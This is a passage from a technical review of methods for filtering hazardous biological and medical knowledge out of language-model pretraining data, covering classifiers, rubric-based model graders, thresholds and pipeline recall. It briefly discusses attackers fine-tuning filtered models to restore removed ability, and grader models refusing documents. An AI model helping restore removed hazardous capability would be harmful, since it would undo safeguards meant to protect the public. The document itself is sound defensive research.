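Encoders still make mistakes that a person would find obvious. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a classifier built on another encoder, GTE-large, which sorts web documents into six levels of harm. Of 975 documents the classifier had placed in the most severe level, the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless. Typical false positives included website registration records, source code and safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's dangers so that people can handle it safely. If severe documents are rare in the data, that could explain much of this result, because even a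 low error rate on the other documents would produce many false positives.

O'Brien and colleagues' classifier removed a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering and a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. The question came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the researchers believe most of the documents they removed from there were false positives.

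### Splitting long documents

An encoder can read only a limited amount of text at once, so longer documents have to be split into chunks. O'Brien and colleagues scored each chunk separately and removed the whole document if any chunk passed the threshold. This can catch a hazardous chapter in an otherwise harmless book but, like the blocklist's two-term rule, it makes false positives more likely for long documents.

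If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance that it removes a harmless document with *n* chunks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes that *p* is 1% and that each chunk holds up to 8,192 tokens.

| Harmless document | Tokens | Chunks | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average web page | 1,200 | 1 | 1% |
| Thesis | 80,000 | 10 | 10% |
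| Large textbook | 400,000 | 49 | 39% |

With chunks of 512 tokens, the most that the original BERT can read, the thesis would have 157 chunks and a 79% chance of removal at the same error rate. In practice, errors tend to cluster, since a virology textbook has many more chunks that look suspicious than an astronomy textbook does, so the average chance of removal for long documents is probably lower than the table suggests. O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only on the annealing data, where documents averaged about 560 tokens, so the rule may also have made little difference to their main models.

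Glarou and Jaggi instead averaged the vectors of a document's chunks and scored the average. Longer documents then don't have more chances of a false positive, but harmless chunks can hide a hazardous one, as harmless words can in fastText. If 48 chunks would each score 0.02 alone and one would score 0.98, the document scores about 0.02. A developer could also score chunks separately and remove only those that score above the threshold. This would save most of the textbook, although a full chunk still holds roughly 6,000 words.

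### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They filtered individual tokens because many documents mix medical text with other text. In their web corpus, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical.

They needed labels for millions of tokens, and got them from the internal activity of another language model. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as drug research. The method has four steps:

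1. **Find medical features.** Rathi and Radford took about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One language model described each feature in words, and another judged from the description whether it was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 left.
2. **Label the clearest tokens.** They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were strongly active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. They required two because some broad features also respond to non-medical subjects such as biochemistry.
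3. **Extend the labels to neighbours.** They also labelled an adjacent token medical if at least one medical feature was active on it, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This picks up whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where "catheter" alone might have passed the second step.
4. **Train a probe.** They trained a linear probe on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. It uses the combined vectors of two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, so it has context from both sides.

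Running Gemma and the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used them only to label the probe's training and test data. They then ran the probe, which needs much less compute, on the rest of the corpus.

The features don't always match the written definition, and the researchers could only accept or reject each one as a whole. Their definition excludes health policy, so if a feature responds to both clinical care and health policy, either choice will mislabel some tokens. They also chose the numerical settings mostly by inspecting the results. Glarou and Jaggi required three active features instead of two when they built their own version.

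If people have already marked the relevant passages, a developer can train a token classifier without a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI (2026) did this for its Privacy Filter, which finds personal information. OpenAI started with an ordinary language model, modified it to use the text both before and after each token, and replaced the output layer with one that labels tokens. The training labels mark where each piece of personal information begins and ends.

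### Why the accuracy scores are not comparable

Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on web documents.

| Classifier | Unit | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | Token | 0.812 |
| Pair of models with 61 million parameters each | Token | 0.880 |
| Pair of models with 224 million parameters each (final) | Token | 0.894 |
| Same final pair | Document | 0.941 |

The smaller pair did better than ModernBERT-large with less than a third of its 395 million parameters. The final pair has more parameters in total than ModernBERT-large, so part of its advantage may come from size. Adding medical papers to the smaller pair's training slightly improved results on the validation data, which was mostly academic papers, but lowered F1 on web text from 0.880 to 0.877.

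The document classifier's higher score doesn't mean that it is a more accurate filter. It was scored against a language model's yes-or-no judgements of whole documents, while the token classifier was scored against labels from the autoencoder features. The units scored also differ, so removing a half-medical document counts as one correct decision for the document classifier, even though the harmless half is lost too. Only about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical, so its precision would be roughly 50% if measured by token.

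F1 scores can differ even for the same unit and almost the same definition. Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier, which used a different encoder and labels from a different language model, scored only 0.78. When they checked the language model's labels against 300 documents they had labelled by hand, the F1 was 0.89. The scores in the table measure agreement with labels from models, not people.

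The token scores are still useful for comparing token classifiers with one another. When Rathi and Radford used each classifier to remove exactly 20% of the corpus, the ones with higher scores generally removed medical ability with less damage to other abilities.

### What the finer unit changed in the trained model

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

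The main measure of filtering's effect was medical loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting medical text. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, reaching a given medical loss took about 7,000 times as much compute with token removal as without filtering, and about 30 times as much with document filtering.

The first figure, a ratio of 7,000, is probably an extrapolation, because it is well outside the range of compute in Rathi and Radford's experiments. They increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that estimate, their largest model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest unfiltered model, which had 61 million parameters.

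Differences on multiple-choice tests were smaller. Both kinds of filtering left models near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did somewhat worse than the document-filtered one on US medical licensing questions and about the same on non-medical subjects. The token-filtered models' written answers were much less accurate. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the document-filtered model at least mentioned contaminated food, while a token-filtered model gave bullying and social media as causes.

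Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The advantage was much smaller when an attacker fine-tuned the model to restore its medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's figures imply that undoing token removal took about nine times as much medical text as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only 1.3 to 2.2 in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They used smaller models and set their document filter to catch nearly all medical documents, which may explain some of the difference. Their token filter also increased loss on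 biology questions by roughly twice as much as their document filter. The finer unit therefore didn't protect biology in that comparison, but they hadn't tuned the two filters to do equal damage to medicine.

Weapons knowledge may also be harder to label by token than medicine. Words such as "catheter" and "diagnosis" identify their subject almost by themselves, but a dangerous protocol may consist mainly of ordinary laboratory terms and be dangerous because of how its steps fit together. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders built for small models may lack suitable features for harder subjects.

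### Learning from weak labels

A developer without suitable features has to use rougher labels. Rathi and Radford tested this by having a language model label whole documents or sentences, then giving every token the label of its source text, so a remark about hospital parking in a medical article would count as medical. Token probes trained on these labels were only slightly less accurate, and the filters built from them still worked, although they fell further behind as the trained models got larger. The method probably works because words such as "the" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so their wrong labels largely cancel out, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

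In a second experiment, they trained a weak token classifier using a pair of models with 13 million parameters each. They used it to label new text, then trained a stronger classifier on those labels using the pair with 224 million parameters each. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one. When they repeated the experiment with document classifiers, the stronger one was consistently less accurate than the weak one.

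One possible reason is that a token classifier has millions of examples, far more than a document classifier, so random labelling mistakes can cancel out. But more examples wouldn't correct a consistent mistake. If the weak labels leave out toxins altogether, a stronger classifier will probably learn to leave them out too.

When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their best token classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can partly compensate for errors by lowering the classifier's threshold.

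Experts could first label whole documents, which is much faster than marking individual phrases. The developer could still train a token classifier on those labels, but the experts would then need to mark the hazardous phrases in a smaller set of documents to test whether the classifier finds them.

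## Grading documents with a language model and a rubric

A model grader reads the written criteria with every document it judges, whereas a classifier learns the criteria only through labeled examples. Apart from cost, the main difficulty is telling whether the grader is applying the rubric or relying on what it had already learned to treat as dangerous.

### What goes into the prompt

A grading prompt states the task, lists the criteria, defines the scale and specifies the answer format. It may also include examples of graded documents.

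O'Brien and colleagues prompted a language model to label web documents with only a 1 or a 0 in brackets, with no reasoning. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a longer format, used to select educational web pages. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then a score from 0 to 5 after a fixed phrase that a program can search for.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a justification can influence the score only if the model writes it first. The justification also gives the developer something to check, but generating one for every document adds to the cost.

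Examples show the grader where the boundary lies. The most informative are pairs of similar documents with different grades, such as a methods section that gives its protocol in full and one that only cites it. Like seed documents, examples can also mislead. If every hazardous example is a research paper, the grader may give research papers higher grades in general.

### Yes or no, a scale, or several questions

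Suppose the document is a museum's web page on the history of the smallpox vaccine. It describes the disease and mentions that manufacturers once grew the vaccine virus on the skin of calves, but it gives no steps or quantities. The table shows how a model might grade it under three rubrics.

| Format | Instructions | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the document contain information on growing, altering or spreading a virus that infects people? | Yes | Remove |
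| Scale | 0: unrelated to such viruses. 1: mentions them. 2: explains them in general terms. 3: describes laboratory methods but omits important details. 4: gives steps a reader could follow. Remove at 3 or above. | 2 | Keep |
| Separate questions | Is the subject a virus that infects people? Does the document describe growing, altering or spreading it? Could a reader follow the description? Remove if all three answers are yes. | Yes, yes, no | Keep |

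The first answer is correct, since the page does contain such information. A better question would have kept the page, but to ask it, the developer would have to rewrite the prompt and grade every document again. With a scale, the developer can store the grades and change the threshold later.

A single scale still combines several things in one number, so a detailed protocol for a harmless virus and a vague description of a dangerous one might both get a 2. Separate questions about the subject and the level of detail avoid this, and they let the developer see which answer led to a removal. People seem to find separate questions easier too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic graders for a language model's output. Three of them found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving one overall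 verdict, and wanted to grade each criterion separately.

The rule that combines the answers can matter as much as the questions. If the developer gave one point for each yes and removed documents with two points, the museum page would go. Requiring a yes to every question keeps it, but a single wrong answer is then enough to keep a hazardous document. If the grader answers each of the three questions correctly for 95% of hazardous documents, and its errors are independent, recall is

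0.95³ ≈ 0.86

or 86%. Each further question that requires a yes lowers it again.

### FineWeb-Edu's five points

The educational rubric in *The FineWeb Datasets* became a model for later work. The researchers used it to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens selected from a web corpus of 15 trillion. The prompt adds up points for these criteria, which are shortened here:

| Point | Criterion |
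|---|---|
| 1 | Has some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Touches on education but doesn't align closely with educational standards, and may be superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | Suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula |
| 4 | Is highly useful at grade-school level and clearly written, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Is outstanding for teaching at that level, thorough and easy to follow |

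The researchers found that having the model add points for each criterion worked better than asking it for a single rating from predefined categories. They think this is because the model can consider the criteria one at a time. They also told the model to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

As written, however, the criteria give an excellent lesson at most 4 points, because it aligns with educational standards and so fails the second criterion. The model probably gives a page that meets one criterion the points for all the earlier ones too. The flaw does little harm when the threshold is 3, but in a hazard rubric it could deny points to the most dangerous documents. A developer can catch it by scoring an obvious case by hand, following the wording literally.

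Researchers still use this rubric. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) only adds information about the language to the prompt. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the rubric to German pages, adds separate prompts for coherence and information value, and trains a separate small model on each set of grades.

### Training a small model on the grades

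Grading a whole corpus with a large model is usually too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a corpus limited to primary-school knowledge, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million at the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Hazard filters seem to face a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues used 4.45 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations to label about 75,000 documents with Llama 3.3 70B. At that rate, labelling the roughly 35 million pretraining documents that their blocklist flagged would take about two-thirds of the computation they used to train their main model, and labelling all 410 million would take nearly eight times as much as training.

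Developers therefore use distillation, training a small model on the large model's grades for a sample. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 random pages. The researchers used 410,000 of these grades to train a linear model on the output of an existing encoder, which they left unchanged. Running the encoder and linear model on the full corpus took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. A language model trained on the selected pages scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on the full corpus.

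The small model had an F1 of 82% at the threshold of 3, but this measures agreement with Llama's grades, not with people's. Errors from the two stages can add up. If a grader flags 90% of hazardous documents and the small model flags 90% of those, the small model catches about 81% of hazardous documents, plus any it flags that the grader missed.

A random sample also works less well for finding hazardous pages. If one page in 1,000 is hazardous, 460,000 random pages contain about 460 hazardous ones, which may be too few to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by having Llama label only documents that the blocklist had flagged.

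The small model may learn the style of highly graded pages along with their content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's small model rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages scored 2 or less before the rewrite and passed the threshold of 3 after it (the abstract gives 7%).

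Some of this increase follows from the rubric, which gives points for clear writing and marks down disorganised pages. But the grader was also too generous. Three people scored each of 100 pages using the same rubric, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama 3.1 70B's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller. A hazard rubric that gives points for "technical detail" could have the same weakness, and the small model could then learn to flag anything written like a methods section.

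A developer can check the grader before distilling it. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes choosing the model, the prompt and the prompt's language by testing combinations on 100 reference texts. People had labelled 50 of these. The other 50 were translated pages that kept their scores from FineWeb-Edu's small model, so half of the test measured agreement with another model. For a hazard filter, experts should label all the reference texts.

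### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues compared a model grader with five other ways of finding CBRN text, then trained language models to see how well the filters worked.

| Method | How it scores a document | Model used |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted grader | Flags text that violates a written CBRN "constitution" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless texts | A small language model |
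| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares an ordinary model with a copy trained further on harmful documents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but with harmful documents in the second model's prompt instead of further training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Adds up evidence from words and pairs of words | None beyond its own word vectors |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names occur | None |

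The holdout-loss methods compare how well an ordinary model and a model that has seen harmful text predict a document. If the model that has seen harmful text predicts it much better, the document probably resembles that text. Chen and colleagues also tried the prompted grader with a second constitution that focused on a different aspect of CBRN.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless texts by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, one without the usual training to refuse, wrote the harmful texts by answering WMDP questions. The prompted grader had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

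These scores are hard to interpret because the harmful and harmless texts came from different question sets. MMLU's science questions resemble those in school and university exams, while WMDP's cover specialist subjects such as enhanced pathogens. A classifier could separate many of the answers by topic or difficulty without recognising anything hazardous. The test also lacked the most useful hard negatives, such as harmless answers about WMDP's subjects.

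For the pretraining experiments, Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, which takes less compute than the prompted grader. They also tested a two-step filter that ran the grader after the classifier. The post doesn't give the exact rule, but presumably this filter removed a document only if both steps flagged it. The researchers trained models from scratch in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples.

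The fine-tuned classifier alone produced the fall in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 33.7% to 30.8% on the CBRN questions, or 33% of the margin above chance. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU or its natural science questions, although the mathematics results were noisy.

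The CBRN score rose slightly with the two-step filter, though the rise could be chance given the margins of error. It is more surprising that adding the method with the best F1 removed the classifier's benefit.

### Why the best grader made a poor filter

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is distribution shift, meaning that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. This is plausible, because web pages are messier than a model's answers to exam questions and often mix several subjects. It would explain why the grader's F1 of 0.96 on the test did not predict its performance on real documents. But the fine-tuned classifier was tested on the same synthetic documents and applied to the same web pages, and it did lower the CBRN score. Distribution shift can therefore explain the difference only if it affected the grader more than the classifier.

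Their second explanation is that the definition of harm was too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model could learn it from labelled examples. This fits the experience of content moderators, who keep adding rules as they meet new cases. However, the post refers readers to *Constitutional Classifiers* for details of the fine-tuned classifier, and in that paper a language model generated the training examples from a written constitution. If Chen and colleagues' examples came from a similar process, they didn't contain distinctions that experts knew but hadn't written down. The examples may still have illustrated the definition in more detail than the prompt did.

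A third possibility, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss, is that the grader followed its definition correctly. WMDP tests proxy knowledge, much of which a model can learn from ordinary research papers. A grader that kept those papers because they contained nothing about weapons would leave the WMDP score high, while a cruder classifier that removed the whole subject would lower it. The two-step filter could therefore have followed the definition more closely and still had a worse test result.

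The published results don't show whether the grader was at fault or WMDP was a poor measure of the definition. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged text and found that the samples matched what they meant to remove, but the check didn't cover hazardous text that a filter missed. Their post also doesn't give counts for the check or report how much text each filter removed. The best evidence would come from having experts judge the documents that the classifier flagged and the grader cleared. If most were hazardous, the grader was wrong to clear them, whereas mostly harmless documents would point to a problem with WMDP.

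### When the same rubric gives different grades

Rewording a rubric can shift a grader's boundary even if the developer's definition stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language models judge records of AI agents' actions under a safety policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators checked that the versions were equivalent. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the share that changed when the same prompt ran again. For three of the four small models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions into their own section at the start.

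GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no such excess, so the problem may mainly affect the cheaper models that developers would use on large collections. When Weng and colleagues switched between a strict policy and a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction. They conclude that the graders react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but their own figures show a much larger response to the real ones.

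Graders follow a policy less closely when it contradicts what they learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models, three of them built for judging safety. When a policy defined harm differently, the models mostly kept to their existing boundary. Some of the moderation models that read a policy directly did the same. Alloula and colleagues point out that Weng and colleagues tested only a shift from strict to lenient. It may be easier to change how much of a known harm a grader allows than to change what it counts as harmful.

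This could be a serious problem for technical hazards, because a dangerous protocol may look like ordinary science while a lurid article about plague looks dangerous. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Alloula and colleagues expected arbitrary labels such as 1 and 2 to weaken the influence of training, because a model doesn't already associate those labels with harm. O'Brien and colleagues' prompt uses 1 and 0, although a model could probably guess what they mean from a list of biological threats.

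A grader may also misjudge a document that contains unfamiliar terms. When Alloula and colleagues added explanations of recent slang and events to the prompt, average F1 rose by 0.06. A hazard rubric could include a short glossary of new names for pathogens or techniques.

Replacing the grader with a newer version may also move the boundary. There is little direct evidence on successive versions of one model, but Mendu and colleagues found that results varied widely when they moved a prompt from GPT-4o to other models. *Repetition over Diversity* rejected two smaller graders for its German pages because they performed worse on average and produced less useful score distributions. If a provider updates a model halfway through a grading run, the two halves of the corpus may have different boundaries.

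Weng and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, the test date and the method used to extract the answers. A developer can also keep a few hundred expert-graded documents and have the model grade them again after every change to the model or prompt. Comparing only the number of documents flagged can miss changes, because 50 new removals and 50 new acceptances would leave the total the same.

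Sometimes the grader gives no usable answer. Weng and colleagues couldn't extract a verdict from Gemini 3 Flash in 55 of 300 cases. A hazard grader may also refuse a document because the subject resembles a request it was trained to decline. Little published evidence shows how often this happens, but refusals would probably be most common for the hazardous documents the filter is meant to catch. If a grader refuses 20 of 100 hazardous documents and the program treats a missing grade as 0, recall can't exceed 80%. The developer should record missing grades separately and send those documents to another model or a person.

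### When people change their criteria as they grade

The people who write a rubric can change their minds about it too. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them discover their criteria. Participants in their study revised their criteria after seeing more outputs, even when they had started by grading examples, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. The study was small, and participants mostly graded short descriptions of people and organisations named in tweets. Hazardous documents are harder to judge and would probably cause more revision.

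For example, a biologist might start with a rubric that marks only complete protocols for removal. After grading 30 papers, they notice that several harmless-looking troubleshooting sections explain why a difficult step usually fails, which may help an attacker more than the protocol itself. They add a criterion for troubleshooting advice, but their first 30 grades still follow the old rubric. If the developer uses all the grades to test a model grader, some of the model's apparent errors will be cases where it correctly followed the new rubric.

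To avoid this, the experts can grade one batch while they revise the rubric, then regrade the whole batch under the final version. The developer should measure the grader's accuracy on documents that nobody used while revising the rubric. The first batch should include every kind of document that is common in the corpus, because experts who have seen only research papers may not think to write a criterion for forum posts.

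## Combining the tools and setting the threshold

Developers often run these tools in sequence. A fast one scans the whole corpus, and a slower one checks only the documents the first one flags. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their blocklist and classifier.

### Recall can only fall

A later stage can clear documents that an earlier stage flagged, but it never receives the documents that the earlier stage let through. Recall therefore stays the same or falls at each stage, while precision usually rises. Suppose a blocklist flags 98% of hazardous documents, a classifier flags 90% of the hazardous ones it receives, and a model grader flags 90% of the hazardous ones that reach it. The recall of the whole pipeline is

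0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. Out of 1,000 hazardous documents, about 206 stay in the corpus, although no stage missed more than 10% of those it received.

Each figure in the multiplication must be measured on the documents that reach that stage. If a developer instead measures the blocklist and the classifier separately on the same hazardous documents and finds recalls of 98% and 90%, their combined recall is between 88% and 90%. It is 88% if the two miss entirely different documents, and 90% if the classifier also misses everything the blocklist misses.

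The pipeline's recall can't exceed that of its weakest stage. The blocklist's recall on web text is unknown, but if it were 70%, even a perfect classifier run on the documents it flags would leave 30% of the hazardous web documents in the corpus. A developer could avoid this limit by removing every document that either tool flags, but would then have to run the classifier on the whole corpus.

### What the pipeline costs

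O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. That total includes preparing the classifier's training data:

| Job | Share of the main model's training computation |
|---|---|
| Rewriting papers with a Llama model | 0.42% |
| Labelling web documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 0.22% |
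| Classifying flagged annealing documents | 0.02% |

Using the classifier only on the annealing data lowers the total to 0.61%. The percentage would also shrink for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text would take about ten times the computation, and the same filter would use less than 0.1% of that amount.

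The estimate counts only arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so it leaves out the blocklist's text search. The filtering run took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours if it occupied all of them throughout. That is 18% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours it took to train one model. Filtering's share is higher in hardware time than in the arithmetic estimate, possibly because the GPUs were idle or inefficient for much of the run.

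### How far the threshold moves the boundary

O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier threshold of 0.0105 for their main experiments and also released an "extra weak" version of the filter with a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0 would remove everything the blocklist flagged.

| Classifier threshold | Annealing documents removed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the blocklist alone) | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
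| 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 returns about 2.6 million documents to the training data, or 59% of those the lower threshold removes. The hazard definition and the labelling prompt are the same at both thresholds, so someone who read only the definition could not tell which filter the developer had used.

The paper doesn't tie the lower number to any level of hazard. O'Brien and colleagues report that they settled on 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing data, and that they did little further tuning because they wanted to avoid overfitting.

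The higher threshold fits Llama's labels better, at least in the total it removes. It removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, or 11% of those the blocklist had flagged. Llama had labelled almost the same share of its sample of flagged web documents hazardous. The documents removed might still differ from those Llama would label hazardous, but the lower threshold must remove more web text than Llama's labels would, and Llama's prompt already biased those labels towards removal.

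A high score doesn't guarantee that a document contains much of the relevant knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 highest-scoring annealing documents, as an attacker might. These models learned less of what WMDP tests than models trained on the WMDP papers, with 150 million tokens used in each case. The papers had an advantage because the WMDP questions came from them. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that the millions of lower-scoring documents contained much of this knowledge.

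### From the test set to the web

The blocklist's published error figures are misleading about how it behaves on the web. On the test set that included web documents, it had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. The set contained 10,809 hazardous documents, so it flagged about 10,600 of them. A precision of 44% means it also flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents, or 69%. However, a third of those harmless documents were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged before they entered the test. Excluding them, it flagged 53% of the harmless documents.

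The same blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the pretraining corpus, a much smaller share than in the test set. Most web pages have nothing to do with biology, while the test set was full of biology papers.

Precision on the corpus also depends on how much of it is hazardous, which nobody has measured. Assume that the share is 0.5% and that the blocklist's recall is 98% on web text too. Out of 100,000 documents, 500 are hazardous and the blocklist flags 491 of them. It flags 8,420 documents in total, so its precision is

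491 / 8,420 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. It removes roughly 16 harmless documents for every hazardous one. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumed share of hazardous documents | Precision of the blocklist |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 6% |
| 1% | 12% |

Llama labelled about 11% of the flagged web documents hazardous, which fits the last row. But the base rate depends on the definition as well as the corpus. Under a definition that covered only protocols detailed enough to follow, far fewer documents would count as hazardous, and precision would fall even though the blocklist flagged the same text.

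A second stage can greatly improve precision. Suppose its classifier flags 90% of the 491 hazardous documents but only 10% of the 7,929 harmless ones. The pipeline then removes 442 hazardous and 793 harmless documents, which raises precision from 6% to 36% and lowers recall from 98% to 88%.

### What the second stage gained and lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model for each combination of filters in the two training stages. In the table below, the first two scores measure proxy knowledge, so lower is better. "Multiple choice" covers the WMDP biology questions that models couldn't easily guess, and "no options shown" covers questions the model answers without seeing the possible answers. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

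| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | No options shown | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both tools | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both tools | Both tools | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both tools | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

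Every filter lowered both proxy scores by at least six points, and the differences among the filters are much smaller. The multiple-choice set has 868 questions, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone, and the other set's is about 1.3 points. The ranking also changes with the test. The third row has the lowest score on multiple choice but the highest of any filter when the model sees no options. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that using the blocklist alone suppresses proxy knowledge slightly more. One would expect this because it removes more text, but the table is weak evidence for it.

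The benefit of the second-stage classifier is clearest in the annealing data. When the blocklist alone filtered the pretraining data, adding the classifier to the annealing filter raised MMLU from 43.2% to 44.8%, almost the unfiltered score. Adding it to the pretraining filter didn't raise MMLU in either comparison. One possible reason is that almost a quarter of the annealing tokens came from academic papers, so the blocklist removed more of the text that helps a model on a test of academic subjects.

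The general average was higher with filtering, at 57.9% compared with 56.1%, but nearly all of this gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model, which would remove about two-thirds of the average gain. A short round of training on multiple-choice questions also raised the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by almost ten points, so the test seems sensitive to changes unrelated to biology.

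O'Brien and colleagues call the third row their most effective setup. It is a sensible choice because it removes most of the proxy knowledge and keeps MMLU scores almost unchanged. The classifier and the blocklist disagreed most often about StackExchange documents, and much less often about scientific papers and web pages.

### Filtering hard with an imperfect classifier

Rathi and Radford argue that even a bad classifier can become a good filter if the developer sets a very low threshold and trains a large enough model. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the unwanted text and much of the harmless text, but a large model can learn what it needs from the rest.

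Suppose a classifier removes 80% of hazardous tokens and 5% of harmless ones at its usual threshold. At a much lower threshold, it removes 99% of hazardous tokens and 50% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold then cuts the remaining hazardous tokens twentyfold, from 20% to 1% of the original amount, but cuts the remaining harmless tokens only by about half, from 95% to 50%.

Rathi and Radford tested the idea on models with up to 521 million parameters, using their filter for medical text. As they removed more tokens, the larger models came closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and other text well. But the most aggressive filters also worsened predictions on non-medical text.

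This test used the paper's best classifier, so it shows that low thresholds can work, but not that they can compensate for a bad classifier. The experiment with randomly reversed decisions can't show that either, because lowering the threshold doesn't correct errors unrelated to the score. A better test would train models on the text that an inaccurate classifier keeps at several thresholds.

The argument is also weaker for the harmless documents a hazard filter removes than for the average harmless document. The harmless text that an aggressive biology filter removes would mostly be virology and immunology, which resemble the hazardous text. A larger model can learn more from the virology that remains, but it can't learn a fact that appeared only in the removed documents.

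### What replaces the removed text

After removing text, a developer can train on a smaller corpus, repeat the remaining text or add other text. The choice affects any comparison with an unfiltered model, because a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on 550 billion tokens, so they repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models.

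When filtering the annealing data with both tools, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. The better MMLU scores with the classifier may therefore come partly from these replacements, and not only from keeping harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

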